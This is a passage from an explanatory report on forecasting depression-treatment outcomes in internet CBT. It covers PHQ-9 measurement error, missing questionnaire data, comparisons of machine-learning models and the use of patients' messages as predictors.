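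False flags are at least as frequent as missed cases. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (Chung, Hanley and colleagues, 2023) compared the item with the Columbia scale, a more detailed set of questions about suicide, in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. The PHQ-9 item flagged 846 of them and the Columbia scale flagged 312. Sensitivity was 74.7% and specificity 74.1%, but the positive predictive value was only 27.5%, so about 613 of the 846 flags were false by the Columbia standard. The item's wording explains part of this, because a patient who sometimes thinks her family would be better off without her, but has no wish to act, can mark the same box as someone with a plan.

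Deaths are even harder to predict. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a systematic review, reports that the item has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% for suicide. These estimates have low certainty and are based on 84,418 patients, of whom 46 died. At those rates, about one in 700 flagged patients would die by suicide.

People's answers can change in both directions when they are asked again in an interview. In *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, six pilots reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. In a later interview, two of the six confirmed them, two described past thoughts and two denied them. A seventh pilot, who had marked "not at all" on the questionnaire, told the interviewer about suicidal thoughts.

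A model that uses a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts learns partly who has them and partly who is willing to report them. A zero on this item is suspect when the patient scores high on everything else, or when the answer drops to zero immediately after a staff member's call, since patients may change their answers once they know what triggers a response.

### How error in the outcome limits accuracy

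Random error in the final score limits the accuracy that even a perfect model could show. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, a study of the English service now called NHS Talking Therapies, gives the PHQ-9 a test-retest reliability of 0.84. Suppose a model somehow knew every patient's true score at the end of treatment. It would explain 84% of the variation in the recorded scores, and its correlation with them would be

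$$\sqrt{0.84} \approx 0.92$$

With a reliability of 0.84 and the SD of 6.14 from Perez Morales's sample, a model that predicted every patient's true score exactly would still have errors with an SD of 6.14 × √(1 − 0.84), or about 2.5 points. It would miss the recorded score by 2 points on average. A real model will do worse because its forecasts of the true score will also contain errors. If a vendor reports a correlation of 0.95 with scores several weeks ahead, the final scores have probably leaked into the model's inputs.

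The limit can be much tighter for rare events. In the earlier rough calculation, measurement error accounted for 1.6 of every 3.6 recorded deteriorations. A model that identified all the true deteriorations and nothing else would catch only the other 2.0, so its measured sensitivity would be 56%.

Consistent errors don't lower this ceiling. If a patient always understates her symptoms, her scores agree with one another and look reliable on a test-retest measure. The model can then predict her understated score accurately, so its reported accuracy will look fine.

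Noise and weak predictors also pull forecasts towards the average, because guessing near the middle reduces the expected error when the score is uncertain. Tieleman and colleagues trained a model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from chatbot conversations, with an average error of 4 points. It correctly placed 1 of 29 users in the lowest severity band and 51 of 127 in the highest. A tool like this can have a respectable average error and still underestimate the sickest patients' scores, so developers should check errors separately for low, middle and high scores.

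### Patients who stop answering

Missing scores can mislead a model when the chance that a score is missing depends on its value, which is called missing not at random. For example, a service that loses touch with patients when they get worse will see mostly the good outcomes. If patients skipped questionnaires at random, the gaps would be harmless.

The best-known evidence comes from BRIGHTEN, two American trials of smartphone apps for depression that recruited through online advertisements and ran entirely remotely. *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Digital Health Studies* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 2,201 participants. Half of them (1,108) never completed a questionnaire after the first day. Their average starting score on the PHQ-9 was 14.4, compared with 13.9 for those who continued. The difference is statistically significant but far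 too small to predict who will leave.

Participants who answered most of their questionnaires and those who answered few both started with an average PHQ-9 score of nearly 14, but over the twelve weeks the first group averaged 9.3 and the second 11.3. People whose score hadn't fallen by at least 5 points by their last questionnaire also stopped answering 7.4 days sooner, on average, than people whose score had. Hamitouche and colleagues conclude that studies like BRIGHTEN may overestimate improvement.

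Some of this difference may come from the method. Someone who stops after two weeks has had little time to improve by 5 points, so stopping early can itself put a person in the "not improved" group. The improvers also started with higher scores (15.3 against 12.6), so they had more room to fall, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Burden also contributed. Control participants, who only received health tips, answered more questionnaires than those asked to play a therapeutic game six times a week.

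*Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* (Chung, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) followed 56 outpatients with psychotic or mood disorders, who answered a daily smartphone survey and had monthly interviews with trained raters. As the researchers expected, patients who were more depressed overall answered about as often as the rest. But patients answered slightly more often in the two weeks before an interview that found them more depressed than was usual for them. Time in the study was the only consistent predictor of missed surveys. The analysis left out interviews that patients missed, for instance because they were in hospital, so the worst periods are probably underrepresented.

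*Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* found no significant difference between patients and healthy controls. After eight weeks, 65.7% of its 151 participants were still answering the PHQ-9, with rates of 74% among those with major depression and 52% among healthy controls.

Differences in recruitment may explain the disagreement. BRIGHTEN's participants had answered an advertisement and had no therapist, while Chung and colleagues' patients came from a hospital whose staff interviewed them every month. Anna has a therapist she has never met in person, so her situation is somewhere in between, and her service can't rely on either study and has to check its own data. One way is to compare the last score before a gap with the scores of similar patients who kept answering. A better way is to phone a random sample of patients who have stopped answering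 and ask them the questionnaire's questions.

### What to do with the gaps

In an invented example, 100 patients finish treatment, and how they are doing affects how likely they are to fill in the last questionnaire.

| True outcome | Patients | Share who answer | Scores recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Little change | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Got worse | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 67% | 67 |

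Deleting the 33 patients without a final score is the simplest approach, but it leaves a sample in which 48% improved and 7% got worse, when the true figures are 40% and 10%. It also removes half of the few patients who deteriorated. Deletion is safe only if missing scores are unrelated to outcomes, or if the model's inputs fully account for the relationship.

Imputation means filling a gap with an estimate based on the patient's other data and on similar patients. Multiple imputation does this several times with different plausible values, so that the analysis reflects the uncertainty. Imputation works well when the recorded data explain the gaps. If Anna's scores were climbing before she stopped, it can take that into account. If she stopped because of a crisis that began the day after her last questionnaire, it will give her an ordinary score. Stone and colleagues advise including the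 day of the study in such models, because gaps become more frequent over time, but warn that no method fully protects against data missing not at random. A developer can at least test how much this matters by making the imputed scores 2, 4 and 6 points worse and checking whether the conclusions hold.

The third option is to give the model the gap itself as an input, such as the number of questionnaires a patient has missed in a row. This avoids guessing the missing score and uses only information available on the day of the forecast. But what a gap means varies from service to service. In BRIGHTEN, people who stopped responding were doing slightly worse, while Chung and colleagues' patients stopped responding when they were slightly *less* depressed than usual. A model trained on one group could get the direction of this relationship wrong in the other. Even BRIGHTEN's two trials differed.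 When Hamitouche and colleagues trained a model on the first trial to predict who would continue after the first day, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was only 0.32 on the second, compared with 0.66 for a model trained and tested on a mixture of both. The meaning of a gap can also change within one service, for instance when it starts sending reminders.

When an input score is missing, it usually makes sense to impute it and record that it was missing. Missing outcomes are harder to handle because there is no score to show whether the patient deteriorated, and imputing one can distort a model's reported accuracy. The only real remedy is to follow up the patients whose outcomes are missing, and even a small random sample of them shows whether they tended to do better or worse than the patients who responded.

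### Whether a score means the same in every group

A model trained on all patients treats a score of 15 as equally serious in each of them. The measurement invariance tests that check whether scores are comparable over time can also check whether they are comparable between groups, and the PHQ-9 has mostly done well on these group tests.

The largest study here, *Measurement invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 across males and females*, used first assessments from 165,872 patients at eight London therapy services and found both questionnaires comparable between men and women. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found that the items worked similarly for people of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin in the Netherlands, in different languages, and whether people answered in an interview, on paper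 or online. In *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9*, a study of nearly 6,000 Argentinians, online and telephone answers were comparable. A service can therefore reasonably phone patients who have stopped answering online and put the scores in the same dataset, although people may be less open with a caller about suicidal thoughts.

Scores on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 are not always comparable between groups of people. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, which used a national sample from Korea, found that scores were comparable between people under and over 65, but not fully comparable between people of different marital status or, because of the sleep item, between men and women. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found no difference between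 racial groups in the United States but a large difference between generations. The suicide item's loading, which measures how strongly the item reflects the depression captured by the whole questionnaire, was 0.90 in Generation Z and fell steadily to 0.36 in baby boomers. In the Seattle research, older people, especially men, were at higher risk of dying by suicide. The item is therefore least connected to the rest of the questionnaire in an age group where missing a warning may be most dangerous. Developers should check whether patients from different groups with the same total score answer each item in the same way, and whether the model's errors differ between those groups.

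Even if answers are comparable across groups, some groups may answer less often. In BRIGHTEN, 34% of Hispanic or Latino participants completed a questionnaire after the first day, compared with 55% of non-Hispanic white participants. The gap is partly because the second trial, which deliberately recruited more Hispanic participants, had a lower response rate overall. A model trained on the completed questionnaires would still have learned much less about Hispanic patients than you would expect from their number in the trials.

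## Building a model from scores and engagement logs

A service can warn about poor progress without machine learning. The chart for NHS therapists uses a simple rule that compares each patient with past patients who had the same starting severity. *Patient-focused research* (2001) describes an early version, with typical recovery curves from more than 10,000 patients. A more complex model has to beat this rule, or one equally simple, to justify the extra work.

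### The expected-response curve

Growth modelling fits a smooth curve to past patients' scores over time. It estimates how scores change on average and how far individual patients differ from that average. *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom change during psychological therapy* found that a straight line fitted PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores poorly. A quadratic curve, which can bend, fitted much better. It showed scores falling steadily, then levelling out slightly.

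*Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery* gives typical numbers for the English service now called NHS Talking Therapies. Patients started at an average of 13.5 on the PHQ-9, improved by 0.9 points between the first and second sessions, and improved by 4.2 points over the first seven. If Anna improved at that pace from her starting score of 16, with one session a week, her expected score after *t* weeks would be

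$$\text{expected score} = 16 - 0.94t + 0.04t^2$$

A real service would fit the curve to people who also started at about 16. That curve would probably fall faster, because high starting scores tend to drop more.

The service also needs an upper limit. The 80% range on the NHS chart is a prediction interval, so 10% of similar patients should score above it and 10% below. If scores follow a bell curve, the upper limit is 1.28 SDs above the expected score. The SDs in this table are invented, and they grow because patients' scores spread out as treatment goes on.

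| Week | Expected score | SD | Upper limit | Anna's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 15 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 13 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 18.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 18.6 | 17 |

Anna's score of 17 is four points above the expected score, and roughly four in five comparable patients would be doing better. She is still on track under this rule, which would flag her only at 19 or more.

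The rule is even more lenient with patients who don't change at all. On this curve the expected score never falls below 10.5. Even if the SD stopped growing at 4.5, the upper limit would never fall below 16.2, so someone who scored 16 every week for twelve weeks would never get a flag. That is no accident. So many patients fail to improve that staying the same is within the normal range. (The formula also starts to rise again just before week 12, because a quadratic always turns back eventually. Developers shouldn't extend such a curve past the sessions they fitted it to.)

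Delgadillo and colleagues used curves calculated from a large set of patients treated in the English service. Their software showed therapists a red signal when a patient's depression or anxiety score passed the upper limit. With one scale, about 10% of patients like those in the reference data will be above the limit at any session, regardless of how many later do badly. With two scales, the share is between 10% and 19%, depending on how closely the two scores move together.

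Clinicians can also set the limits by judgement instead of calculating them. Lambert (2002) compared the two approaches and found that the statistical curves identified patients who got worse more accurately. But the clinicians' rules flagged patients sooner and were more likely to pick out the most seriously disturbed ones.

An expected-response curve needs only two scores, which is a big advantage, but it is limited because the service fixes it on the first day from starting severity alone. Bone's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Predicting Symptom Trajectories*, describes a system that updates its forecast as new scores arrive, combining them with a profile of the patient from before treatment.

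### From regression to neural networks

Linear regression turns several scores into one forecast by giving each a weight. An invented example for the PHQ-9 might be

$$\text{final score} = 0.5 + 0.1 \times \text{start} + 0.2 \times \text{week 3} + 0.4 \times \text{week 4}$$

For Anna this gives 0.5 + 1.6 + 2.8 + 6.8 = 11.7. That is above the cut-off of 10 and more than half her starting score, so the model predicts treatment failure. If she had scored 12 in week 4 instead of 17, the forecast would be 9.7, which counts as a success. A computer finds the weights that would have produced the smallest errors for past patients. These weights add up to less than 1, which allows for regression to the mean by pulling extreme scores towards the average.

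Regression assumes that a one-point rise matters equally for everyone. A decision tree avoids this assumption by sorting patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the week 4 score is above 14 and then whether the patient has been inactive for more than five days. Its forecast is the average outcome of past patients with the same answers. A single tree is unstable because changing a few patients in the training data can change its questions. A random forest therefore averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each grown from a random sample of patients and usually with a random choice of variables at each question. Boosting grows trees one after another, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it.

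A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations and adjusts thousands of weights or more during training. A recurrent network processes the scores in order and updates a set of numbers, its running memory, with each new score. In principle it can distinguish a patient whose score went from 16 to 12 and back from one whose score stayed at 16. A regression with a separate weight for each week can also make some of these distinctions.

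More flexible models can find patterns that regression misses, but they can also overfit, meaning they fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers guard against this by testing the model on patients whose data were not used to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the patients into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once.

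### What the platform records

Anna's platform keeps an engagement log, an automatic record of how she uses the service. It includes her logins, the days since she was last active, the modules she has opened, the number and length of her messages, and how long she takes to fill in each questionnaire. The log still provides data when she skips a questionnaire.

A developer has to turn questionnaire scores and engagement logs into numbers that were available on the day of the forecast. If the forecast is made at week 4, "modules completed" must count only the modules completed by then. A total from the end of treatment would already reflect whether the patient dropped out.

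If the day of the week is coded from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, a model treats Sunday and Monday as far apart although they are adjacent. The usual remedy is to place the days on a circle. The Stockholm group did this in its 2024 model comparison, but its published formula divides by 6 instead of 7, so Sunday and Monday get the same value. This probably made little difference to the forecasts, but such errors are hard to notice in a model with many variables.

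### The Stockholm comparison

In *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome*, Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024) systematically tested whether the extra data and complexity help. They used records from 6,695 patients who had twelve weeks of guided internet CBT at the Stockholm clinic between 2008 and 2019. Of these, 3,076 had depression, 1,767 had panic disorder and 1,852 had social anxiety disorder.

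The models predicted each patient's score after treatment. The researchers then sorted the forecasts into successes and failures by the same rule as Forsell's thesis. They varied the following choices:

- **Variables.** One set contained only weekly symptom scores, age and sex. Another, chosen by the researchers, added engagement logs, homework and further background information. For two more, a statistical method compressed everything the clinic had collected into a smaller number of variables.
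- **Missing data.** The researchers either imputed missing values or removed patients who had any.
- **Algorithm.** They compared linear regression with nine others, including random forests and two kinds of boosting, but no neural networks.
- **Patients.** They built models for each disorder and, with the first two variable sets, for all three disorders together.

This makes 280 combinations. The researchers repeated them at six points, from the first screening to week 4, for a total of 1,680 models.

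These are the results at week 4 with all patients pooled and missing values imputed. *R*² is the share of the variation in final scores that the model explains.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on scores, age and sex | 77.8% | 0.54 |
| Average of the nine other algorithms, chosen variables | 78.1% | 0.56 |
| Linear regression, chosen variables | 79.0% | 0.58 |
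| Random forest, chosen variables | 80.7% | 0.60 |

The best model beat the simplest by 2.9 points of balanced accuracy. About 1.2 of those points came from the added variables and 1.7 from replacing regression with a random forest. Each model's balanced accuracy typically varied by about two points between test groups, so Hentati Isacsson and colleagues reasonably conclude that no algorithm was clearly superior.

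The average of 78.1% is a weak test of whether more complex models predict better, however. Five of the nine algorithms are forms of linear regression or close relatives, which give each variable a weight and add up the results, so they would be expected to perform much like ordinary regression. Comparing the random forest with regression on the same variables is more informative, and it still shows only a small gain.

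Other choices mattered more than the algorithm. Averaged over all the week 4 models, the two small variable sets reached about 72%, while the two compressed sets reached 67% and 61%. The compression probably diluted the symptom scores by mixing them with dozens of less relevant answers. Removing patients with missing data discarded 55% of patients on average and also lowered balanced accuracy at week 4 from 71.3% to 65.8%.

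### Whether pooling flatters the result

The model for all patients looks better than the models for single disorders. With the chosen variables and imputation, the average at week 4 was 74.4% for depression, 73.7% for panic disorder and 74.0% for social anxiety, about four points lower than for all patients together.

Part of the difference may be a real benefit, because the pooled model learns from more patients. *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes*, a later study from the same clinic, pools the three groups because this helps model development. But a pooled model can also score higher just by using the diagnosis, since failure rates differ between disorders. In Forsell's thesis, treatment failed for 24% of this clinic's patients with panic disorder and 77% of those with social anxiety.

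Suppose half the patients with depression also fail, and a rule predicts failure for everyone with social anxiety and success for everyone else. Among 100 patients with the same mix of disorders as in the comparison, about 51 would fail. The rule would correctly flag 22 of them (42% sensitivity) and wrongly flag 6 of the 49 who succeeded (87% specificity), giving a balanced accuracy of about 65%. But because it can't tell apart patients with the same disorder, its balanced accuracy within any single disorder would be exactly 50%.

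The results before treatment fit this explanation. The pooled random forest already reached 71.8% at screening, when it had no information about how anyone was responding to treatment. Models for single disorders were much less accurate before treatment.

Anna's therapist knows that she has depression, so he needs a model that predicts which patients with depression will do well. The relevant figure for him is 74%. A fairer way to judge a pooled model is to train it on everyone and report its accuracy for each disorder separately.

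### Outcomes that nobody measured

Of the 6,695 patients, 1,017 (15%) never filled in the final questionnaire. Hentati Isacsson and colleagues used a random forest to estimate each missing final score from the patient's other data, and treated the estimate as the outcome when they trained and tested the models.

An imputed outcome is a prediction. If a patient's scores were 30, 28, 29 and 30 before she stopped answering, the imputation will probably give her a high final score, and any reasonable model will predict one too. The evaluation will then count the model's forecast as correct, although nobody knows how she fared.

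The researchers tested the effect of imputing outcomes by imputing only the predictors and leaving out patients without a measured outcome. Average balanced accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.6%. If the 15% of patients with imputed outcomes accounted for the whole fall, the models must have classified about 98% of them correctly. This estimate is rough because it treats balanced accuracy as plain accuracy. A figure that high is plausible because the models were predicting another algorithm's estimates for these patients.

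With measured outcomes only, the random forest's lead over linear regression also shrank, from 1.7 points to 0.5 (76.0% against 75.5%). Hentati Isacsson and colleagues acknowledge that imputing with a random forest could have favoured that algorithm.

They also defend the method, citing recommendations to include outcomes when imputing. They say they can't tell whether the higher figure reflects bias or better data. The lower figure has its own bias because it measures accuracy only for patients who filled in the last questionnaire. Still, a forecast can only be checked against what happened, so a buyer should ask for results on measured outcomes. A developer can train on imputed outcomes as long as the test patients have measured ones.

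Within single disorders, using only measured outcomes, the average at week 4 was 69.4% for depression, 68.1% for panic disorder and 70.2% for social anxiety. These figures are only slightly above 67%, the researchers' threshold for clinical usefulness. For a patient like Anna, a realistic expectation is around 70%, well below the headline 80.7%.

### What logs add once scores are known

In the Stockholm comparison, the larger variable set improved linear regression by 1.2 points, but the nine other algorithms gained only 0.2 points on average, from 77.9% to 78.1%. The larger set also included homework and background information, so even this small improvement can't be credited entirely to engagement logs.

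*Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) tested logs more directly and in a much larger sample, 45,876 clients of SilverCloud, a commercial platform that most English talking-therapy services offer. The researchers, from Microsoft and SilverCloud among others, trained recurrent networks to predict reliable improvement. For each review period, the interval between a supporter's check-ins, the networks received counts of 1,133 types of action, such as viewing a particular page or adding an entry with a particular tool. Review periods lasted 1.8 weeks on average.

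The table shows PHQ-9 results on the data the researchers used to choose between models. The predicted event is improvement, so sensitivity is the share of improving clients the network identified.

| Input | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs alone | 71.2% | 1.6% | 99.5% |
| Total scores alone | 83.8% | 49.9% | 97.6% |
| Answers to each item | 83.7% | 50.3% | 97.3% |
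| Logs and total scores | 83.9% | 55.1% | 95.6% |

Judging from the figures, clients improved in about 29% of the cases the network classified. Always predicting "no improvement" would therefore be right 71.1% of the time, so the network using logs alone had learned almost nothing. Adding logs to scores raised accuracy by 0.15 points. The network then identified more of the clients who improved, but partly because it also wrongly predicted improvement more often. When the researchers fixed specificity at 95%, adding logs raised sensitivity from 53% to 56%, and at 97% the gain was less than a point. They chose the simpler model, which uses scores alone.

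Prasad and colleagues suggest that engagement helps people by changing their symptoms, so the weekly scores already reflect most of its effect. Their engagement counts may also have been too crude, since people can open a page without reading it.

*The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT* (Hammerfald, Jahren and Solbakken, 2025) gives some idea of which records are worth keeping. The study used logs from 514 patients with depression or anxiety on the Scandinavian platform Braive. Patients who started more modules and completed more activities improved more on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. The number and length of messages, from patients or clinicians, were not linked to improvement. More logins and more minutes online were not linked to improvement in depression and were linked to slightly less improvement in anxiety.

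Time online may be an imperfect measure of engagement. Patients aged 45 to 65 spent an average of 807 minutes on the platform, compared with 570 minutes for those aged 26 to 34, but age did not predict outcome. Hammerfald and colleagues suggest that older patients may be slower with computers or talk to their therapists more by video. Time online also leaves out most exposure, the practice of facing feared situations that is central to CBT for anxiety, because it happens away from the screen.

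The module totals cover the whole treatment, so the finding about modules isn't a forecast. Patients may carry on because they feel better, and carrying on gives them more time to improve. The analysis can't show whether knowing that a patient completed three modules by week 4 would improve a prediction based on their week 4 score.

Phones and wristbands supply another kind of log. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Longitudinal Mobile Health Measures in the Dynamic Track of Patients*, followed 229 patients with major depression at four Chinese hospitals for twelve weeks. Clinicians rated the patients' depression five times, and the researchers sorted these ratings into four patterns, including fast decline and late rebound. They tried to predict each patient's pattern from baseline information, mood ratings on a phone and sleep recorded by a wristband.

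Overall accuracy was 54.35% for a decision tree, 60.87% for a random forest and 56.52% for boosting. These percentages correspond to 25, 28 and 26 correct predictions among the 46 patients (20%) held out for testing, so the best and worst algorithms differ by three patients. The 95% confidence interval for the random forest runs from about 46% to 74%. Always guessing the most common pattern would have been right for about 41% of patients.

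Without the phone and wristband data, accuracy was below 50%, so the measurements may be informative. But they came from the same twelve weeks as the pattern they were supposed to predict, so Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't give an early warning within that period. They also acknowledge that they sorted all the patients into patterns before splitting off the test group, which leaked information into the test. Patients were asked to rate their mood every day, but half did so on five days or fewer.

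### Whether a neural network beats a simple trend

Prasad and colleagues also compared their recurrent network with simpler methods that used the same scores. A moving average that gave more weight to the latest scores did better than logistic regression (the yes-or-no version of linear regression), random forests and boosting. The network beat the moving average once three or more scores were available. In *Making the most out of timeseries symptom data*, Hentati Isacsson, Zantvoort and colleagues (2024) also ask whether models that account for the order of scores do better. They call repeated symptom scores the strongest predictor of outcome.

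On new clients from the same platform, the network's accuracy was 82.4% over all time points and 87.8% when it had at least three scores. These figures need some caution because the outcome was each client's last available score, and the researchers evaluated forecasts up to and including the time of that score. For a client who stopped after the third questionnaire, the inputs to the third forecast apparently included the outcome.

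High accuracy also doesn't show how the network would perform as a warning system. With scores alone, it correctly classified 97.6% of the non-improvers (its specificity) but only half the improvers. It would therefore flag 84% of all cases, and 83% of those warnings would be right, compared with 71% if it flagged everyone. Prasad and colleagues chose a high specificity because they considered it worse to overlook someone who needs more help than to offer help unnecessarily. A supporter with a full caseload might prefer far fewer warnings.

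Most of the network's errors were understandable. It wrongly predicted no improvement when a client's scores stayed flat for three reviews and then dropped suddenly, and it wrongly predicted improvement when an early fall reversed. Many other errors involved clients whose final change was close to the 6-point threshold, where measurement error alone can decide the label.

### What each week of waiting costs

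Forecasts improve as scores accumulate. In Stockholm, the pooled random forest went from 72.6% just before treatment to 80.7% at week 4, or about two points a week. In a group of 100 patients, half of whom will fail treatment, waiting another week would therefore add about two correct classifications. But every patient whom the earlier forecast would have flagged loses one of the twelve weeks in which a therapist could change the treatment.

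Hentati Isacsson and colleagues chose week 4 as a compromise that leaves eight weeks to act. The random forest had already passed the 67% mark for each disorder at week 2, although with imputed outcomes. A service could therefore make a tentative forecast at week 2 and update it weekly.

Waiting to make a forecast also excludes people. Prasad and colleagues recommend showing forecasts after three reviews, typically within the first six weeks. They estimate that almost 60% of clients would never receive one, because those clients would have left, changed programme or finished by then. The accuracy of a week 6 model therefore applies only to patients who are still in the programme in week 6. Developers should report how many of the patients who started treatment received a forecast, as well as how often the forecasts were right.

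### Models that predict deterioration itself

All the questionnaire models above predict success, failure or improvement. Fewer models predict worsening, and their results are weaker. Haley's wristband model identified none of the deteriorations, but its reported accuracy is 91.4% because that share of the 1,975 time points had no deterioration.

The weights Haley used in training may have made things worse. About 30% of participants deteriorated at some point, but only 8.6% of time points were deteriorations. Haley gave deteriorations extra weight to balance a 30–70 split. If the weights came from that split, each deterioration counted about 2.3 times as much as an ordinary time point, when balancing 8.6% would have required a factor of nearly 11. Better weights couldn't have helped if the data had no useful signal, but a developer predicting rare events should calculate weights from the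 unit the model predicts, which here is the time point, not the participant.

Yuan and colleagues' system for cancer patients predicts worsening with modest accuracy, but those patients had regular hospital treatment, so its performance may not carry over to internet CBT.

A rise in scores may not match what patients mean by getting worse. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own accounts, found that deterioration also involves losing the ability to function and feeling overwhelmingly depleted, which symptom scores alone don't capture. A service that wants to predict these changes would first have to measure them, for example with a short questionnaire about work and daily life.

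For now, a model that predicts whether treatment will succeed, like the one in the tool Bjurner and colleagues are testing, is more practical for Anna's service. It will mostly flag patients who are not improving, rather than patients who are getting worse. The expected-response curve can run alongside it with almost no extra work and will flag patients whose scores are unusually high for their starting point.

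## Using what patients write

Questionnaires and engagement logs leave out most of what Anna tells her therapist. Her score rose to 17 in a week that she described as hard in her homework report, and the report might explain why. Patients in guided internet CBT write a lot of text like this. With their consent, software can read their messages to forecast treatment outcomes or to find messages that someone should read at once. So far, software has been much better at finding urgent messages than at forecasting outcomes.

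### From words to numbers

A model can only calculate with numbers, so the developer first has to convert the text. The simplest method is to count words. Common words such as "week" reveal little, so developers usually give more weight to words that few patients use. The standard formula is called term frequency-inverse document frequency (TF-IDF):

$$\text{weight} = \text{times the patient uses the word} \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{all patients}}{\text{patients who use the word}}\right)$$

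Suppose 6,000 patients have written to the service, of whom 4,500 have used "week" and 300 have used "hopeless". If Anna has written "week" five times and "hopeless" twice, "week" gets a weight of 5 × ln(6,000/4,500) = 1.4 and "hopeless" gets 2 × ln(6,000/300) = 6.0. Anna's messages become a long row of such weights, mostly zeros, which a regression can use like symptom scores.

Single words are usually weak clues. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), people who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire used words like "I" and "my" more often than people with lower scores. The difference was 0.21 to 0.37 standard deviations, depending on how far back the researchers looked. If usage follows a bell curve, a random person from the high-scoring group would use these words more often than a random person from the lower-scoring group only 56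 to 60% of the time.

Word counts treat "exhausted" and "drained" as unrelated. Word vectors solve this problem by giving each word a list of perhaps 300 numbers, learned from a huge amount of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The developer can then average the lists for all the words in Anna's messages. But averaging ignores word order, so "I don't feel hopeless any more" ends up close to "I feel hopeless".

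Language models take the surrounding words into account. Developers trained BERT, one of the best known, to predict hidden words in a large body of text. It splits a passage into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts the passage into 768 numbers that depend on how the words fit together, so "tired" affects the numbers differently in "tired after work" than in "tired of being alive". A developer can fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on the service's own messages and outcomes. BERT's main practical limit is that it can process only about 510 tokens at a time.

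A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also label text without further training. The developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, that asks for a score or a yes-or-no answer. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used a prompt containing a shortened version of the human coders' manual and eight labelled examples. Prompts without examples did not reliably separate suicidal language from general distress. The researchers also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0 so that the same text would get the same label.

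### Whether messages improve the forecast

In *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes*, the Stockholm group tried to predict 6,613 patients' scores after twelve weeks of internet CBT. They used the 68,094 messages patients and therapists exchanged in the first 28 days, including homework answers, which came to about 3,200 words per patient.

They compared three ways of representing the text. The first was TF-IDF. The second was a Swedish version of BERT, which read the first 128 and last 382 tokens of each patient's text. The third, BELT, applied BERT to five stretches of text, which covered the full text for 44% of patients. For comparison, a linear regression used only the diagnosis and the symptom scores up to week 4, and a dummy model predicted the average outcome for everyone.

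The table converts the researchers' errors, which they report as a share of each questionnaire's range, into points on the 54-point MADRS-S.

| Input | Balanced accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dummy model) | 55% | 9.7 points |
| Messages alone, BERT | 60% | 9.2 points |
| Messages and scores, BERT | 68% | about 8 points |
| Scores alone, linear regression | 70% | 7.6 points |

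The dummy model should have scored 50% but scored 55%. The extra points may come from the rule that sorts predictions into successes and failures. The rule depends on each patient's starting score and questionnaire, so even a constant forecast counts as success for some patients and failure for others. BERT's 60% should therefore be compared with 55%, and that difference was not statistically significant. BERT's error was significantly smaller than the dummy model's, but only by about half a point.

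Adding messages to the scores didn't help. The combined model's 68% is too close to the 70% from scores alone to show that messages did harm, especially since the researchers filled in the missing data only three times, which left wide margins of error. The 70% was a low benchmark, since linear regression on scores, age and sex reached 77.8% in the group's 2024 comparison, which used largely the same patients.

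The study is a poor test of word counts because the TF-IDF model's test statistics are identical to the dummy model's, even when the TF-IDF model also had the symptom scores. The regression settings the researchers tried probably penalised large weights so heavily that every weight shrank to zero, so the model made the same forecast for everyone. The researchers cite earlier work on homework texts from 1,986 patients with depression, in which TF-IDF did better than word vectors. That work used text from closer to the end of treatment and only patients with complete data, both of which make prediction easier.

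BERT is small by current standards, and a newer model might extract more from the same messages. The researchers had to keep the data inside the clinic's computing environment, which limited how much training they could do. They suggest analysing patients' and therapists' text separately and asking clinicians which exchanges matter.

Some evidence suggests that the right kind of text can add predictive information to a questionnaire score. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) asked people to write about their past two weeks and complete a depression questionnaire, which they repeated three weeks later. The emotional tone of the writing predicted changes in scores, even after accounting for current symptoms and mood. AI ratings of tone were as useful as human ratings. These participants were answering a question about their lives,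 while messages in internet CBT are often about homework or technical problems. Anna's service could add one open question to the Sunday questionnaire and test whether the answers improve its forecasts. Until such a test succeeds, a service with weekly scores has little reason to include messages in its outcome model.

### Estimating a score from conversation

Text might be more useful when there is no questionnaire score. Tieleman and colleagues built a model that estimates PHQ-9 scores from conversations with a chatbot, Ash. They used data from 3,953 people who had filled in the questionnaire before their first conversation and then exchanged at least ten messages with Ash within a week. The typical user exchanged 80 messages.

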